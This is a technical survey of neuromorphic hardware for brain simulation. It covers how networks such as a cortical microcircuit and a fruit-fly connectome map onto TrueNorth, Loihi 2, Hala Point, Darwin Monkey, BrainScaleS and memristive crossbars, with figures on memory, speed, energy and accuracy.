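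Runs are also harder to repeat exactly when cores don't wait for one another. SpiNNaker2's software lets a late core finish its step instead of discarding spikes. The core may then count a spike from the new step as part of the old one, so two runs with the same settings can differ. The software reports these delays to the user. neuroAIx, whose boards wait for one another, can repeat a simulation bit for bit.

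## Mapping networks to TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and Hala Point

SpiNNaker's cores fetch their synapses from external memory. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips have no external memory, so each core stores a group of neurons and the synapses that lead to them. Synaptic data never travel far, but each core has little memory, so anyone mapping a network onto these chips has to divide it into pieces that fit.

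Such chips are only partly event-driven. A core processes synapses only when a spike arrives, but it updates its neurons in every time step.

### How a TrueNorth core works

Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza presented TrueNorth in *Science* in 2014. The chip has 4,096 cores with 256 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons each, about a million in total. It drew 63 milliwatts while processing video.

In each core, 256 input lines cross the 256 neurons. One bit at each of the 65,536 crossings records whether there is a synapse. These bits take up 8 of the core's 12.75 kilobytes of memory. The weights are stored separately. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), each neuron has four 9-bit weights, and each input line has a type from 0 to 3 that selects one of them.

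Suppose a neuron has the weights 5, 2, −3 and −8 for line types 0 to 3. When a spike arrives on a line of type 2, the core reads that line's row of bits. If the bit for this neuron is 1, the core adds −3 to the neuron's voltage. Every type 2 input to this neuron therefore has the same weight.

This restriction can make even small circuits hard to build. In *Spiking Linear Dynamical Systems on Neuromorphic Hardware for Low-Power Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2018), a circuit for multiplying vectors needed one input type for each dimension, plus another for the incoming signal. Above three dimensions, the designers had to rearrange the circuit and use more neurons.

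For the microcircuit model, four weights would almost be enough, since Dasbach and colleagues reproduced its statistics with three. The larger obstacle is fan-in, the number of synapses a neuron receives. A TrueNorth neuron can have at most 256 inputs, one from each input line in its core, while a neuron in the microcircuit model has an average of 3,880 from within the network. All the neurons in a core share these lines, and with a connection probability of 10%, each would use about 26 of them. The unused crossings between lines and neurons would be what *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) calls dark silicon, chip area that does nothing.

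*Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) explains that each TrueNorth neuron can send its spikes to only one input line on one core, which limits fan-out. A neuron with 3,880 targets would need at least 16 copies of itself. TrueNorth's 1 ms time step is also too long for the microcircuit model, and its synapses cannot learn.

### What changed with Loihi and Loihi 2

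Intel released Loihi to outside researchers in 2018 and Loihi 2 in 2021. Most of the Loihi figures below come from Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*.

| | TrueNorth | Loihi | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 28 nm | 14 nm | Intel 4 |
| Cores per chip | 4,096 | 128 | 128 |
| Neurons per chip | 1 million | 128,000 | up to 1 million |
| Synapses per chip | 256 million | 128 million | up to 120 million |
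| Weights | four 9-bit values per neuron | 1 to 9 bits per synapse | 8 or 9 bits in recent work |
| Delays | 1 to 15 steps | limited range | 18 steps in the fly model below |
| Neuron model | fixed | fixed, with adjustable parameters | programmable |
| Learning on the chip | no | yes | yes, with more general rules |
| Value carried by a spike | none | none | up to 32 bits |

Loihi's cores can change their own weights during a run. The user programs a learning rule that combines a reward signal sent to many synapses with traces, which are fading records of recent spikes in the sending and receiving neurons. Loihi 2 can give each receiving neuron its own signal, such as the size of its error.

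Loihi 2 also replaces the fixed neuron equation with a short program. Its neuron states have up to 24 bits, according to *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026), so modellers still have to convert their equations to limited-precision arithmetic. A spike can carry a number that multiplies the weight at each synapse it reaches. This helps with AI networks, but most brain models don't need it because their spikes are all alike.

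Intel reports that congestion on the links between chips limited performance in Pohoiki Springs, a system of 768 first-generation Loihi chips. Loihi 2 reduces this congestion because one spike message can cross to another chip and then spread to several cores there. But a larger network still needs more chips, because Loihi 2 has no external memory to expand.

Loihi 2's maximum of 120 million synapses per chip is a poor guide to the size of brain model that fits. Each of the chip's 128 cores has up to 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, which gives about 131 million bits in total. That is 1.1 bits per synapse, too few for an 8-bit weight, let alone the identity of the target neuron. The maximum can therefore be reached only with very simple synapses or with regular wiring patterns that can share storage.

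### Fitting a fly's brain onto 12 chips

A fruit fly's brain was the first that researchers mapped onto Loihi 2 neuron by neuron. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025) started from FlyWire, a wiring map of an adult fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The network model they used merges all the synapses between the same two neurons, which leaves about 15 million connections. It is closer to a brain emulation than the microcircuit model because its wiring is measured and covers the whole brain, but its neurons all share the same time constants and threshold.

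The average neuron has about 110 connections, but a few have far more. The largest fan-in is 10,356 and the largest fan-out is 9,783. Putting the same number of neurons on every core would therefore overfill some cores and leave most of the others nearly empty.

Wang and colleagues first rebuilt the model in STACS, a simulator that can divide a network into parts, and checked that its firing rates matched those from Brian 2, the conventional simulator they used as a reference. They then rewrote the neuron equation for Loihi 2 with fixed-point numbers and 0.1 ms steps, so the model's 1.8 ms delay became 18 steps.

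Wang and colleagues next had to compress the wiring. A spike message on Loihi 2 carries the numbers of a chip, a core and an entry in that core's memory. The entry lists which neurons should receive input and how much each should get. The team tried two ways of using these entries.

One method was to give each sending neuron its own entry on every core where it has targets. A spike then needs only one message per core, but the core has to store every connection. Some neurons had too many inputs to fit on a core, even alone. Wang and colleagues cut these neurons to 4,096 inputs each by keeping a sample and rescaling the weights. This version used 20 chips.

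The other way was to let senders share entries. Suppose 2,000 neurons connect to neuron A with a weight of 1, and another 300 with a weight of 2. The core needs only two entries for all 2,300 senders, one that adds 1 to A and one that adds 2. Because many weights in the fly's brain are small whole numbers, sharing reduced the largest number of entries for a single neuron from 10,356 to 165. The whole network fitted on 12 chips with no connections removed.

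This method saves memory but requires more messages. A neuron with 9,783 targets must send 9,783 messages each time it fires, whereas a SpiNNaker core would send a single packet. The method also depends on fixed weights, because if the connections could learn, the 2,000 senders with a weight of 1 would soon need separate entries. So the fly model fits on 12 chips only without on-chip learning, one of Loihi's main features.

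The weights range from −2,405 to 1,897, but the 9-bit format covers only −256 to 255. Wang and colleagues set the 1,091 weights outside this range, 0.007% of the total, to the nearest limit.

Finally, a simple program assigned the neurons to cores. It took them in order and moved to another core whenever the next neuron would exceed a limit on neurons, incoming entries or outgoing connections. The cores held an average of 96 neurons, though a Loihi 2 core can hold up to 8,192. They used only 56% of their memory on average because the lists of outgoing messages reached a separate size limit first.

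### How closely the activity matched

To test the result, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and recorded which others fired. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over ten runs and plotted it against the rate in Brian 2. Most rates matched, but some neurons fired more often than in Brian 2, and a cluster of very active ones fired less often.

Wang and colleagues traced both differences to known approximations. Limiting the large weights raised some firing rates. Others were low because the external stimulus acted directly on the voltage in Brian 2 but passed through the slower synaptic input on Loihi 2. When they made the same two changes in STACS, it reproduced the chip's firing rates. This is good evidence that the mapping itself introduced no serious errors.

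But only 0.3% of the neurons fired in the sugar test, so it provides little evidence about whether the rest of the network would behave correctly. The comparison also covered only firing rates, not the irregularity and correlations that the microcircuit tests require.

### Speed at low and high activity

Wang and colleagues also measured speed at higher activity by making every neuron fire at random at a chosen average rate. They scaled the weights down so far that incoming spikes had almost no effect on firing. These runs therefore show how fast the chips process a given load, but the activity is not realistic.

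| Activity | Brian 2: seconds per second of model time | Loihi 2: seconds per second of model time | Loihi 2 faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test, about 0.1 spikes per neuron per second | 4.42 | 0.054 | 82 times |
| 0.5 spikes per neuron per second | 10.1 | 0.19 | 54 times |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 | 11 times |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.75 | 6.6 times |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.79 | 2.4 times |

Loihi 2 ran the sugar test almost 19 times faster than real time, but it fell behind real time at rates just above five spikes per second. Wang and colleagues report that Loihi 2 was about 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2 overall, with 1 ms steps on Loihi 2 and 0.1 ms steps in Brian 2. With equal steps, Loihi 2 was 2.4 to 82 times faster.

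Longer time steps helped much less when neurons fired often. Going from 0.1 ms to 1 ms made the sugar test 4.3 times faster, but the gain was only 25% at five spikes per neuron per second, when the chips spent most of their time delivering spikes.

Brian 2 is also a weak baseline. The 15 million connections would take up about 105 megabytes at 7 bytes each, which fits easily on any modern GPU, but Wang and colleagues did not test the GPU simulators GeNN or NEST GPU. Loihi 2 would probably still be faster on the sugar test, because a GPU spends several microseconds per step just launching kernels, while the Loihi 2 chips needed only 5.4 microseconds for the whole step. A GPU might well be faster at higher firing rates.

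Per synaptic event, Loihi 2 ran the fly network about 200 times more slowly than the IPUs used by Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit model. At 40 spikes per second, the fly network produces about 60,000 synaptic events in each 0.1 ms step, and the 12 Loihi 2 chips took 579 microseconds to process them. Four IPUs process about 96,000 events per step of the microcircuit model in 4.4 microseconds. The IPUs are much larger chips, and the fly's uneven wiring is harder to distribute, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Sending a separate message for every connection probably accounts for much of it.

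A fly's brain can also be simulated in real time without neuromorphic chips. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated a larger network on one low-cost FPGA, using the same 0.1 ms steps. The network covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. While it received images of handwritten digits, the FPGA took an average of 87 ms to run each 100 ms of model time.

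Ye kept the neurons in on-chip memory and the connections in ordinary external memory. When a neuron fires, the FPGA stores a single 64-bit entry pointing to that neuron's list of connections, and reads the list only when the spike is due, 1.8 ms later. This works because all the connections have the same delay, and it more than halved the memory traffic compared with immediately storing a separate entry for each synapse. The FPGA has little speed to spare, since very bright images caused so many spikes that it fell behind real time. Loihi 2's advantage for a network of this size is faster simulation when few neurons are active.

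### Hala Point has few synapses for its neurons

Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, is the largest machine built from Loihi 2 chips. It has 1,152 of them in a case the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

Dividing the two gives about 110 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in the microcircuit model has 3,880 and one in real cortex has about 10,000. A cortex model would therefore use up the available synapses long before the available neurons. The table shows how many neurons Hala Point could hold if each had 3,880 synapses, under three assumptions about storage.

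| Assumption | Synapses | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's stated maximum | 128 billion | 33 million |
| One byte per synapse, with all synapse memory in use | 18 billion | 4.6 million |
| As many connections per chip as in the fly model | 1.4 billion | 370,000 |

The one-byte estimate is optimistic because it includes space for a synapse's weight but not for the identity of its target. The fly estimate is the only one based on an actual brain model. That model has about 110 connections per neuron, the same ratio as Hala Point, yet each chip held only about 1% of its stated maximum for both neurons and synapses. Nearly half the memory was unused, so better software could fit more on each chip.

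Loihi 2 can also generate random connections from a seed, a form of procedural connectivity. Intel says this can increase the number of synapses more than 80-fold. As on GPUs, the method doesn't help with measured wiring or learned weights.

Intel says that Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. Such a figure should come with a firing rate and a time step, because the fly network ran anywhere from 19 times faster than real time to almost 6 times slower on the same chips. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain, but in the same announcement describes the machine as "not intended for neuroscience modeling". Its main purpose is AI research, and Sandia planned to use it for problems in physics and computer science.

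Loihi 2 was still the newest chip on Intel's research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, in July 2026.

### Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, a machine with even more neurons, in August 2025. EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), published on the city government's website, says the machine has 960 Darwin 3 chips, supports more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and typically draws about 2,000 watts. Its developers hope neuroscientists will use it for simulations, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

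Darwin Monkey's comparison with a monkey's brain is based on its number of neurons. It has about 50 synapses per neuron, less than half of Hala Point's ratio. The model of the macaque's visual areas that Knight and Nowotny ran on one GPU has about 5,900. At that density, Darwin Monkey's 100 billion synapses would support about 17 million neurons, less than 1% of the advertised number.

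## Running networks on analog circuits: BrainScaleS

The digital machines described so far recalculate their neurons' equations in every time step. BrainScaleS instead uses analog circuits whose physical behavior follows those equations. The first version, BrainScaleS-1, runs at 10,000 times real time, about 440 times faster than the four IPUs. But circuits are harder to control than programs, and researchers have to shrink and alter a model of cortex to fit it on the hardware.

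### How a circuit follows the neuron's equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire equation describes a capacitor with a leak, so a chip can solve it using a physical capacitor that leaks charge. In BrainScaleS-2, according to *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020), the membrane voltage is a real voltage across a capacitor, and transistors act as an adjustable resistor through which the charge leaks away. The time constant is τ = C/g, where C is the capacitance and g is the leak conductance (the inverse of the resistance). When the voltage reaches the threshold, the circuit sends out a digital spike and briefly connects the capacitor to the reset voltage.

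Synapses work on the same principle. Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* that when a spike arrives, a BrainScaleS-2 synapse produces a current pulse that lasts about 4 nanoseconds and has a height proportional to the stored weight. A neuron's excitatory synapses share one long wire, where their currents add up, and its inhibitory synapses share another. Each wire stores charge like a capacitor, and a resistor returns its voltage to baseline over a period about 1,000 times longer than the pulse. The neuron therefore receives an input that jumps and then decays exponentially, like the synaptic currents in the microcircuit model.

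The speed comes from small capacitances and relatively large currents. A cell with a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak conductance of 20 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 ms. A circuit with 2 picofarads and 2 microsiemens has a time constant of 1 microsecond. Its capacitance is 100 times smaller and, at the same voltage, its current is 100 times larger, so its voltage follows the same curve 10,000 times faster. Carver Mead's early circuits used transistors at very low voltages, where little current flows. Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) report in *From Clean Room to Machine Room* that BrainScaleS-1 operates its transistors in strong inversion, at higher voltages where more current flows.

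The circuits also add two terms to the basic equation. One makes the voltage rise sharply just before a spike, and the other is a current that builds up with activity and slows the neuron's firing. On BrainScaleS-2, users can switch both off to get a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

A SpiNNaker core can update hundreds of neurons in turn, but an analog circuit runs a single neuron continuously. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) point out in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* that the circuit can't be shared between neurons or stopped.

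### One wafer with 384 chips

BrainScaleS-1 uses a whole 20-centimetre silicon wafer, which manufacturers would normally cut into separate chips. The Heidelberg group adds a layer of wiring to connect the wafer's 384 chips. The wafer is made with a 180 nm process, which is older than SpiNNaker's. Forty-eight FPGA boards around the wafer exchange spikes and settings with ordinary computers.

Each chip has 512 neuron circuits, and the whole wafer has about 197,000 circuits and 44 million synapses. A single circuit has only 224 synapses (220 on newer wafers), but users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with more than 14,000 synapses, which reduces the number of neurons available. The average neuron in the microcircuit model has 3,880 inputs and would need at least 18 circuits. The whole model would fill about seven wafers even if every synapse on them were usable.

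### Calibrating circuits that differ

No two manufactured transistors of the same design are exactly alike, a problem engineers call device mismatch. Two neuron circuits with identical settings can therefore have different time constants and thresholds. These differences stay the same over time, so the Heidelberg group can measure them once and correct for them.

One example is the refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire. A current called I_pulse controls its length. The calibration software sets the resting voltage above the threshold, so the neuron fires continuously, and measures the interval between spikes at the highest I_pulse. It then repeats the measurement at lower settings. The extra time between spikes is the refractory period τ_ref, and the software fits the results to

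I_pulse = 1 / (c₀ + c₁ τ_ref).

It stores c₀ and c₁ for each neuron. When a user later asks for a refractory period in milliseconds, the software uses them to calculate the current that neuron's circuit needs.

Calibration does not remove all the errors. BrainScaleS-1 stores most neuron settings as electric charge in analog memory cells, and the stored value varies slightly each time the software writes it. Synapse strengths are harder to calibrate because the system can record only 12 membrane voltages at a time. Measuring every circuit would take too long, so the software uses one average conversion for the whole wafer. Dasbach and colleagues showed that the microcircuit model tolerates random differences between individual weights, but the error does not average out when a circuit responds too strongly to all its inputs.

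Calibration cannot correct every circuit. On one fully assembled wafer, the software excluded 14.6% of the neuron circuits, most of them because they failed calibration.

### Mapping a network and losing synapses

The user describes the network in PyNN, a Python-based language that NEST also accepts. The mapping software assigns the model's neurons to circuits, finds routes for their spikes and then looks for a free synapse for every connection. Sometimes none is within reach and the software has to leave the connection out, which is called synapse loss.

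*Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) explains how synapses are lost. Neurons share the wires, called buses, that carry spikes across the wafer, and in practice each bus serves up to 59 senders. On the receiving chip, a circuit called a synapse driver feeds the spikes from one bus into two rows of synapses. Each chip has 224 drivers, so its neurons can receive spikes from at most 224 × 59, or 13,216, different senders. A bus takes up a whole driver even if only a few of its senders have targets on the chip.

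Vogginger and Mayr estimate that the largest randomly connected network without synapse loss has between 3,360 and 6,720 neurons when the connection probability is at least 8%. Denser networks fall at the lower end of this range. The connection probability in local cortex is around 10%, so a wafer with 197,000 neuron circuits can hold only a few thousand neurons connected like those in cortex.

The mapping software lost more synapses than estimated. At a connection probability of 1%, the estimated loss was close to zero up to 13,216 neurons, but the software began losing synapses at 6,000 neurons and lost more than 10% at 10,000. At a probability of 5%, it lost more than 25% at 10,000 neurons. Only one in eight of the possible switches between buses and drivers exists, so a bus may have no switch to a free driver. The tests used the first version of the mapping software, and Vogginger and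 Mayr expect better results from the newer one.

*Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) identifies three main distortions in BrainScaleS: synapse loss, inaccurate weights, and delays that the user cannot set. A spike's delay on the wafer depends on its route, whatever delay the model specifies.

### The microcircuit model on BrainScaleS-1

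After mapping, the computer loads the settings onto the wafer and the input spikes into memory on the FPGA boards. The boards then start at the same moment, send in the spikes on schedule and record the network's own spikes. When the run ends, the computer reads the recording and converts the spike times back into model time.

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used this procedure to run a reduced microcircuit model at 10,000 times real time. They reduced the model from about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, and strengthened the weights to make up for the missing inputs. A network of that size should have about 3 million synapses at the original connection probabilities, so mapping seems to have removed about a fifth of them.

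They also made changes that had nothing to do with size:

- A raised resting voltage replaced the random background input.
- The effect of each incoming spike now depended on the neuron's voltage, as the circuits require.
- The synaptic currents decayed more slowly, because the circuits could not match the original time constant.

Schmidt and colleagues made the same changes in NEST, including the lost synapses and typical circuit differences, and compared the results with the wafer's. The firing rates of the eight populations were similar over nine seconds of model time, so the wafer can run the adapted model with roughly the right rates. This is weaker evidence about the original model. The comparison did not cover irregularity or correlations, and a scaled-down network would not preserve the original correlations anyway.

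A second test used a simpler random network with 2,083 neurons and varied its input and inhibition. The wafer produced the same broad patterns of activity as the NEST simulation, but its firing rates differed from the simulation's above about 30 spikes per second because the synaptic input circuits saturated.

### A year of model time in 53 minutes

Schmidt and colleagues ran the reduced microcircuit for 53 minutes, which corresponds to just over a year of model time. When they measured its firing rates again, the rates were still similar to those in the simulation. The four IPUs would need about 16 days to simulate a year of activity, although they would be running the full model.

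The network had fixed weights, so nothing was supposed to change during the simulated year. The run shows that the circuits stay stable for an hour at full speed, but it did not simulate a year of learning. It also did not record every spike. The memory on all 48 boards holds about 6 billion spikes, according to figures in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026), but the network would have fired nearly 800 billion times even at the original model's average rate.

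Schmidt and colleagues put the machine's throughput at 162 billion synaptic events per second of wall-clock time, more than seven times that of the IPUs. They estimated that each event used less than 12 nanojoules, assuming that the whole system drew 2,000 watts. They did not measure the power and expect it to be considerably lower. However, that throughput implies that the neurons fired about 6.8 times per second of model time, twice as often as in the original model. Extra spikes lower the energy per event if power is constant, so at the original rate the same 2,000 watts would give about 26 nanojoules per event.

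The speed and energy figures exclude setup. Loading a new network takes about a minute. After that, changing the inputs and weights, running ten seconds of model time and reading out the results together take about ten seconds, although the circuits are active for only a thousandth of a second. The next table shows the overall speed for longer runs, assuming the overhead stays at ten seconds.

| Model time | Time on the circuits | Total time | Overall speed |
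|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.001 s | 10 s | real time |
| 15 minutes | 0.09 s | 10.1 s | 89 times real time |
| 1 day | 8.6 s | 18.6 s | 4,600 times |
| 1 year | 53 min | 53 min | nearly 10,000 times |

By this estimate, once their program is loaded, the four IPUs would finish sooner than BrainScaleS-1 on any run shorter than about four minutes of model time. Short runs on BrainScaleS-1 also use more energy per event. If it drew 2,000 watts throughout, a ten-second experiment would use about 120 microjoules per event, 10,000 times the published figure. BrainScaleS-1 is therefore most useful for very long runs of a network that a researcher has already worked out in simulation, as Schmidt and colleagues also recommend.

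### BrainScaleS-2

The second generation moved to a 65 nm process and normally runs at 1,000 times real-time speed. One chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses. It stores its neuron settings digitally, which makes them more accurate, and it can measure many circuits at once during calibration. Users can also link circuits to form neurons with dendrites.

BrainScaleS-2 mainly adds flexible plasticity. BrainScaleS-1 can only change weights according to the relative timing of spikes. On BrainScaleS-2, each synapse has a sensor that measures how closely the spikes of its sending and receiving neurons follow one another. Two small processors on the chip read these sensors, along with the neurons' voltages, and run a program that changes the weights. According to *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), the processors can also alter the connections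 and the neuron settings. Because all this happens on the chip, learning doesn't have to wait for an outside computer. At 1,000 times real time, a day of learning would take about 86 seconds.

However, the 512 neurons on one chip are too few for most brain models. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a rack-mounted case for 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses in total. FPGAs carry spikes between chips in 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. Those latencies come from a prototype that linked only four chips, because the central FPGA board had only four connections. The FPGA boards draw about 400 watts, more than ten times as much as the chips.

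*Scaling up BrainScaleS-2* (2026), an announcement by EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure that offers BrainScaleS to outside users, mentions plans for at least 120 chips. Together they would hold 61,000 neurons but only 15 million synapses, a twentieth of the number in the microcircuit model.

### What happens when spikes leave the wafer

Schmidt and colleagues say that the speed of BrainScaleS does not depend on the size of the network. This is true of the circuits, since each neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits run at once. It has also held for a larger network on a single wafer. In 2023, the Heidelberg group ran a chain of 190 groups, with 19,000 neurons spread over 230 chips. A burst of spikes crossed the whole chain in 60 microseconds, or 600 ms of model time. But each group sent spikes only to the next one, which made the network much easier to map onto the hardware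 than a piece of cortex.

Spikes between wafers have to travel through the FPGAs. Vogginger and colleagues measured a delay of 230 nanoseconds from an FPGA to a chip on the wafer. At 10,000 times real time, this is 2.3 ms of model time, longer than the microcircuit's average excitatory delay of 1.5 ms. Software can compensate by sending planned input early, but it can't do this for spikes from another wafer because their timing isn't known in advance. To match the average inhibitory delay of 0.75 ms, the whole network could run at most about 3,300 times faster than real time. The full path between two wafers is longer, so the real limit would be lower.

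The links also have limited capacity. Each chip can receive one spike from its FPGA every 56 nanoseconds, or about 1,800 per second of model time. Vogginger and colleagues tested this limit by simulating 500 very active neurons in software and sending their spikes to the wafer and back. With 15 neurons assigned to each chip, almost every spike arrived. With 20 neurons per chip, 3% of spikes were lost because many neurons fired in bursts, even though average traffic was less than half the link's capacity. With 40 neurons per chip, 13% were lost.

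A digital machine can slow down to wait for late spikes, but analog neurons keep running at the same speed, so a bottleneck causes spikes to arrive late or go missing. The claim about speed is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that a larger network still behaves as it should.

More wafers would not solve the problem of synapse loss either. A chip could hold about 28 full-size microcircuit neurons, which together would need input from roughly 60,000 different senders if the wiring is random, but the chip can receive from only 13,216. *BrainScaleS Large Scale Spike Communication using Extoll* (Thommes, Buwen and colleagues, 2021) lists the full microcircuit as one of the first planned uses for linked wafers, but three years later Schmidt and colleagues still ran the reduced version on a single wafer.

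BrainScaleS-2 has a similar problem with delays between chips. The delay is 1.3 microseconds, which is 1.3 ms of model time at 1,000 times real time. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that this is about a tenth of a typical membrane time constant and that users can lower the speed if the delay causes problems. For cortex, though, synaptic delays set a stricter limit. Matching the average inhibitory delay would mean slowing down to about 580 times real time, and matching the microcircuit's shortest delays of 0.1 ms would mean slowing down to about 77 times.

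Direct links between chips could remove most of this delay. Heinemann and Schemmel have designed a routing chip for BrainScaleS-2 that, in simulation, passes a spike to its neighbour in 16 nanoseconds. On a grid of 16 by 16 chips, the longest route has 30 hops and would take 0.48 microseconds, or 0.48 ms of model time at full speed. The simulated router copies every spike to all its neighbours, and Heinemann and Schemmel expect that a router that selects destinations would take longer.

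## Storing synapses in memristive crossbars

In BrainScaleS, every synapse is a circuit that holds a weight and turns it into a current. A memristive device does both with a single resistor, whose resistance can be set by a voltage pulse and stays the same without power. Many such devices fit into a dense grid, or crossbar, which adds up the inputs to many neurons at once. But the connections in a brain are too sparse to fill a grid. The largest biological network reported to have run on a crossbar appears to have 179 neurons.

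### Adding up spikes with a grid of resistances

Resistive memory (RRAM) has a thin insulating layer, often hafnium oxide, between two metal electrodes. Ielmini and Pedretti (2025) explain in *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* that a first strong pulse forms a conductive filament through the insulator. A voltage in one direction then opens a gap in the filament, which raises the resistance, and the opposite voltage closes the gap. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A short, strong current melts a small region, which cools too fast to crystallise, and a longer, weaker pulse recrystallises it.

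Both kinds store a weight as a conductance G, the inverse of resistance. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the device produces a current I = G × V, so the device multiplies the voltage by the weight. In a crossbar, each row wire belongs to a sending neuron, each column wire belongs to a receiving neuron, and a device sits at every crossing. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into a column add up.

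Suppose neurons A and B send spikes to neurons C and D, and a neuron that fires puts 0.1 volts on its row. Conductances are in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA).

| | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance in row A | 10 µS | 50 µS |
| Conductance in row B | 30 µS | 20 µS |
| Current if only A fires | 1 µA | 5 µA |
| Current if both fire | 4 µA | 7 µA |

A 1,000-by-1,000 grid would do the same for a million synapses in one step, whereas digital cores deliver spikes one synapse at a time.

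A conductance can't be negative, so AI chips often use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other. Brain models may not need the second device, because their neurons are usually either excitatory or inhibitory. A designer could put the inhibitory rows in a separate grid and subtract its summed currents from those of the excitatory grid.

### Resistive and phase-change memory compared

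Most recent measurements come from small arrays. Hong, Du and colleagues tested 64 resistive devices (*Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory*, 2025), and Dalgaty, Moro and colleagues tested 4,096 (*Mosaic*, 2024). Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM built a 10 × 8 array of phase-change cells (*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, 2026). In the table, F is the width of the smallest feature the manufacturing process can print.

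| | Resistive memory | Phase-change memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cell size | 4F² to 6F² in the densest storage chips | depends on a transistor that must carry 50 to 90 µA |
| Levels | 9 (Dalgaty and colleagues) | 18, each written to within 2% |
| Stability | 0.05% variation over 1,000 reads (Hong and colleagues) | conductance falls by about 7% in a day |
| Energy per write | under 1 picojoule in the best single devices | up to about 160 picojoules |
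| Write cycles tested | 30 million (Hong and colleagues) | 1 million |

The lowest write energy for resistive memory comes from *Filament-free memristors for computing*, which also mentions an endurance of more than a trillion cycles. These are records for individual devices, and a full array would probably do worse. The phase-change figure is a rough estimate for a slow write of 90 µA at 2 volts for 900 nanoseconds.

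Phase-change cells drift because the glassy region slowly becomes less conductive. The standard formula is G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν), where ν is the drift coefficient. Syed and colleagues measured a median ν of 0.006, so a conductance read one second after writing falls by about 7% in a day and 10% in a year. In an earlier version of their cell, a thin conducting layer beside the phase-change material had already made the drift coefficient up to 20 times smaller than in conventional cells. Their array multiplied with a precision of more than 5 bits, compared with the usual 3 or 4.

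The microcircuit model doesn't need even that much precision, since Dasbach and colleagues reproduced its statistics with three weight values. Learning needs more, because many plasticity rules change a weight by small amounts. Designers can increase precision by spreading one weight over several cells, each holding some of its digits. But Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* that recombining the digits magnifies the errors in the leading ones.

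Learning also wears out the cells. If every synaptic event changed a weight, a synapse in the microcircuit model would need 3.2 writes per second of model time. The phase-change cells would reach their tested limit after 3.6 days of model time, and the resistive ones after about 109 days. On a machine running 20 times faster than real time, the phase-change cells would reach that limit in just over four hours.

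### Converters, wires and leakage

The current from a column is analog, so a digital neuron needs an analog-to-digital converter to read it. Hong and colleagues cite an AI chip design in which converters accounted for up to 87.8% of the energy and 75.2% of the area. In simulation, their own converter, also made from memristive devices, used 15 times less energy than the best existing designs.

Converters add even more overhead in a brain simulation than in an AI network. An AI network typically drives many rows at once, so one conversion covers many multiplications. In the microcircuit model, spikes are so rare that a grid with 256 rows would receive any in only about one time step out of 12, nearly always on a single row. With only one row active, each conversion would read at most one synapse.

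An analog neuron at the end of each column would avoid the conversion. But *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications* reports that such neurons usually take dozens of transistors, too many to fit the narrow spacing of the columns. Analog feedback without a digital processor works on a small scale. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang built a 96-variable memristive chip that solves a network-dividing puzzle this way. The fastest reported result came from a simulation of a larger design.

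The wires have resistance too, so devices far along a wire receive less than the full voltage. If every device carries the same current I and the wire between neighbouring devices has resistance r, the voltage lost along N devices is

ΔV = r I (1 + 2 + … + N) ≈ r I N²/2.

Ielmini and Pedretti take r = 1 ohm, I = 10 µA and N = 128 as an example. The formula gives a loss of 82 millivolts, which would be most of a 0.1-volt read signal, though they print 8 millivolts. Doubling the wire's length quadruples the loss, so designers build many small grids instead of one large one. A sparse network would lose less voltage, because most of its devices would carry little current.

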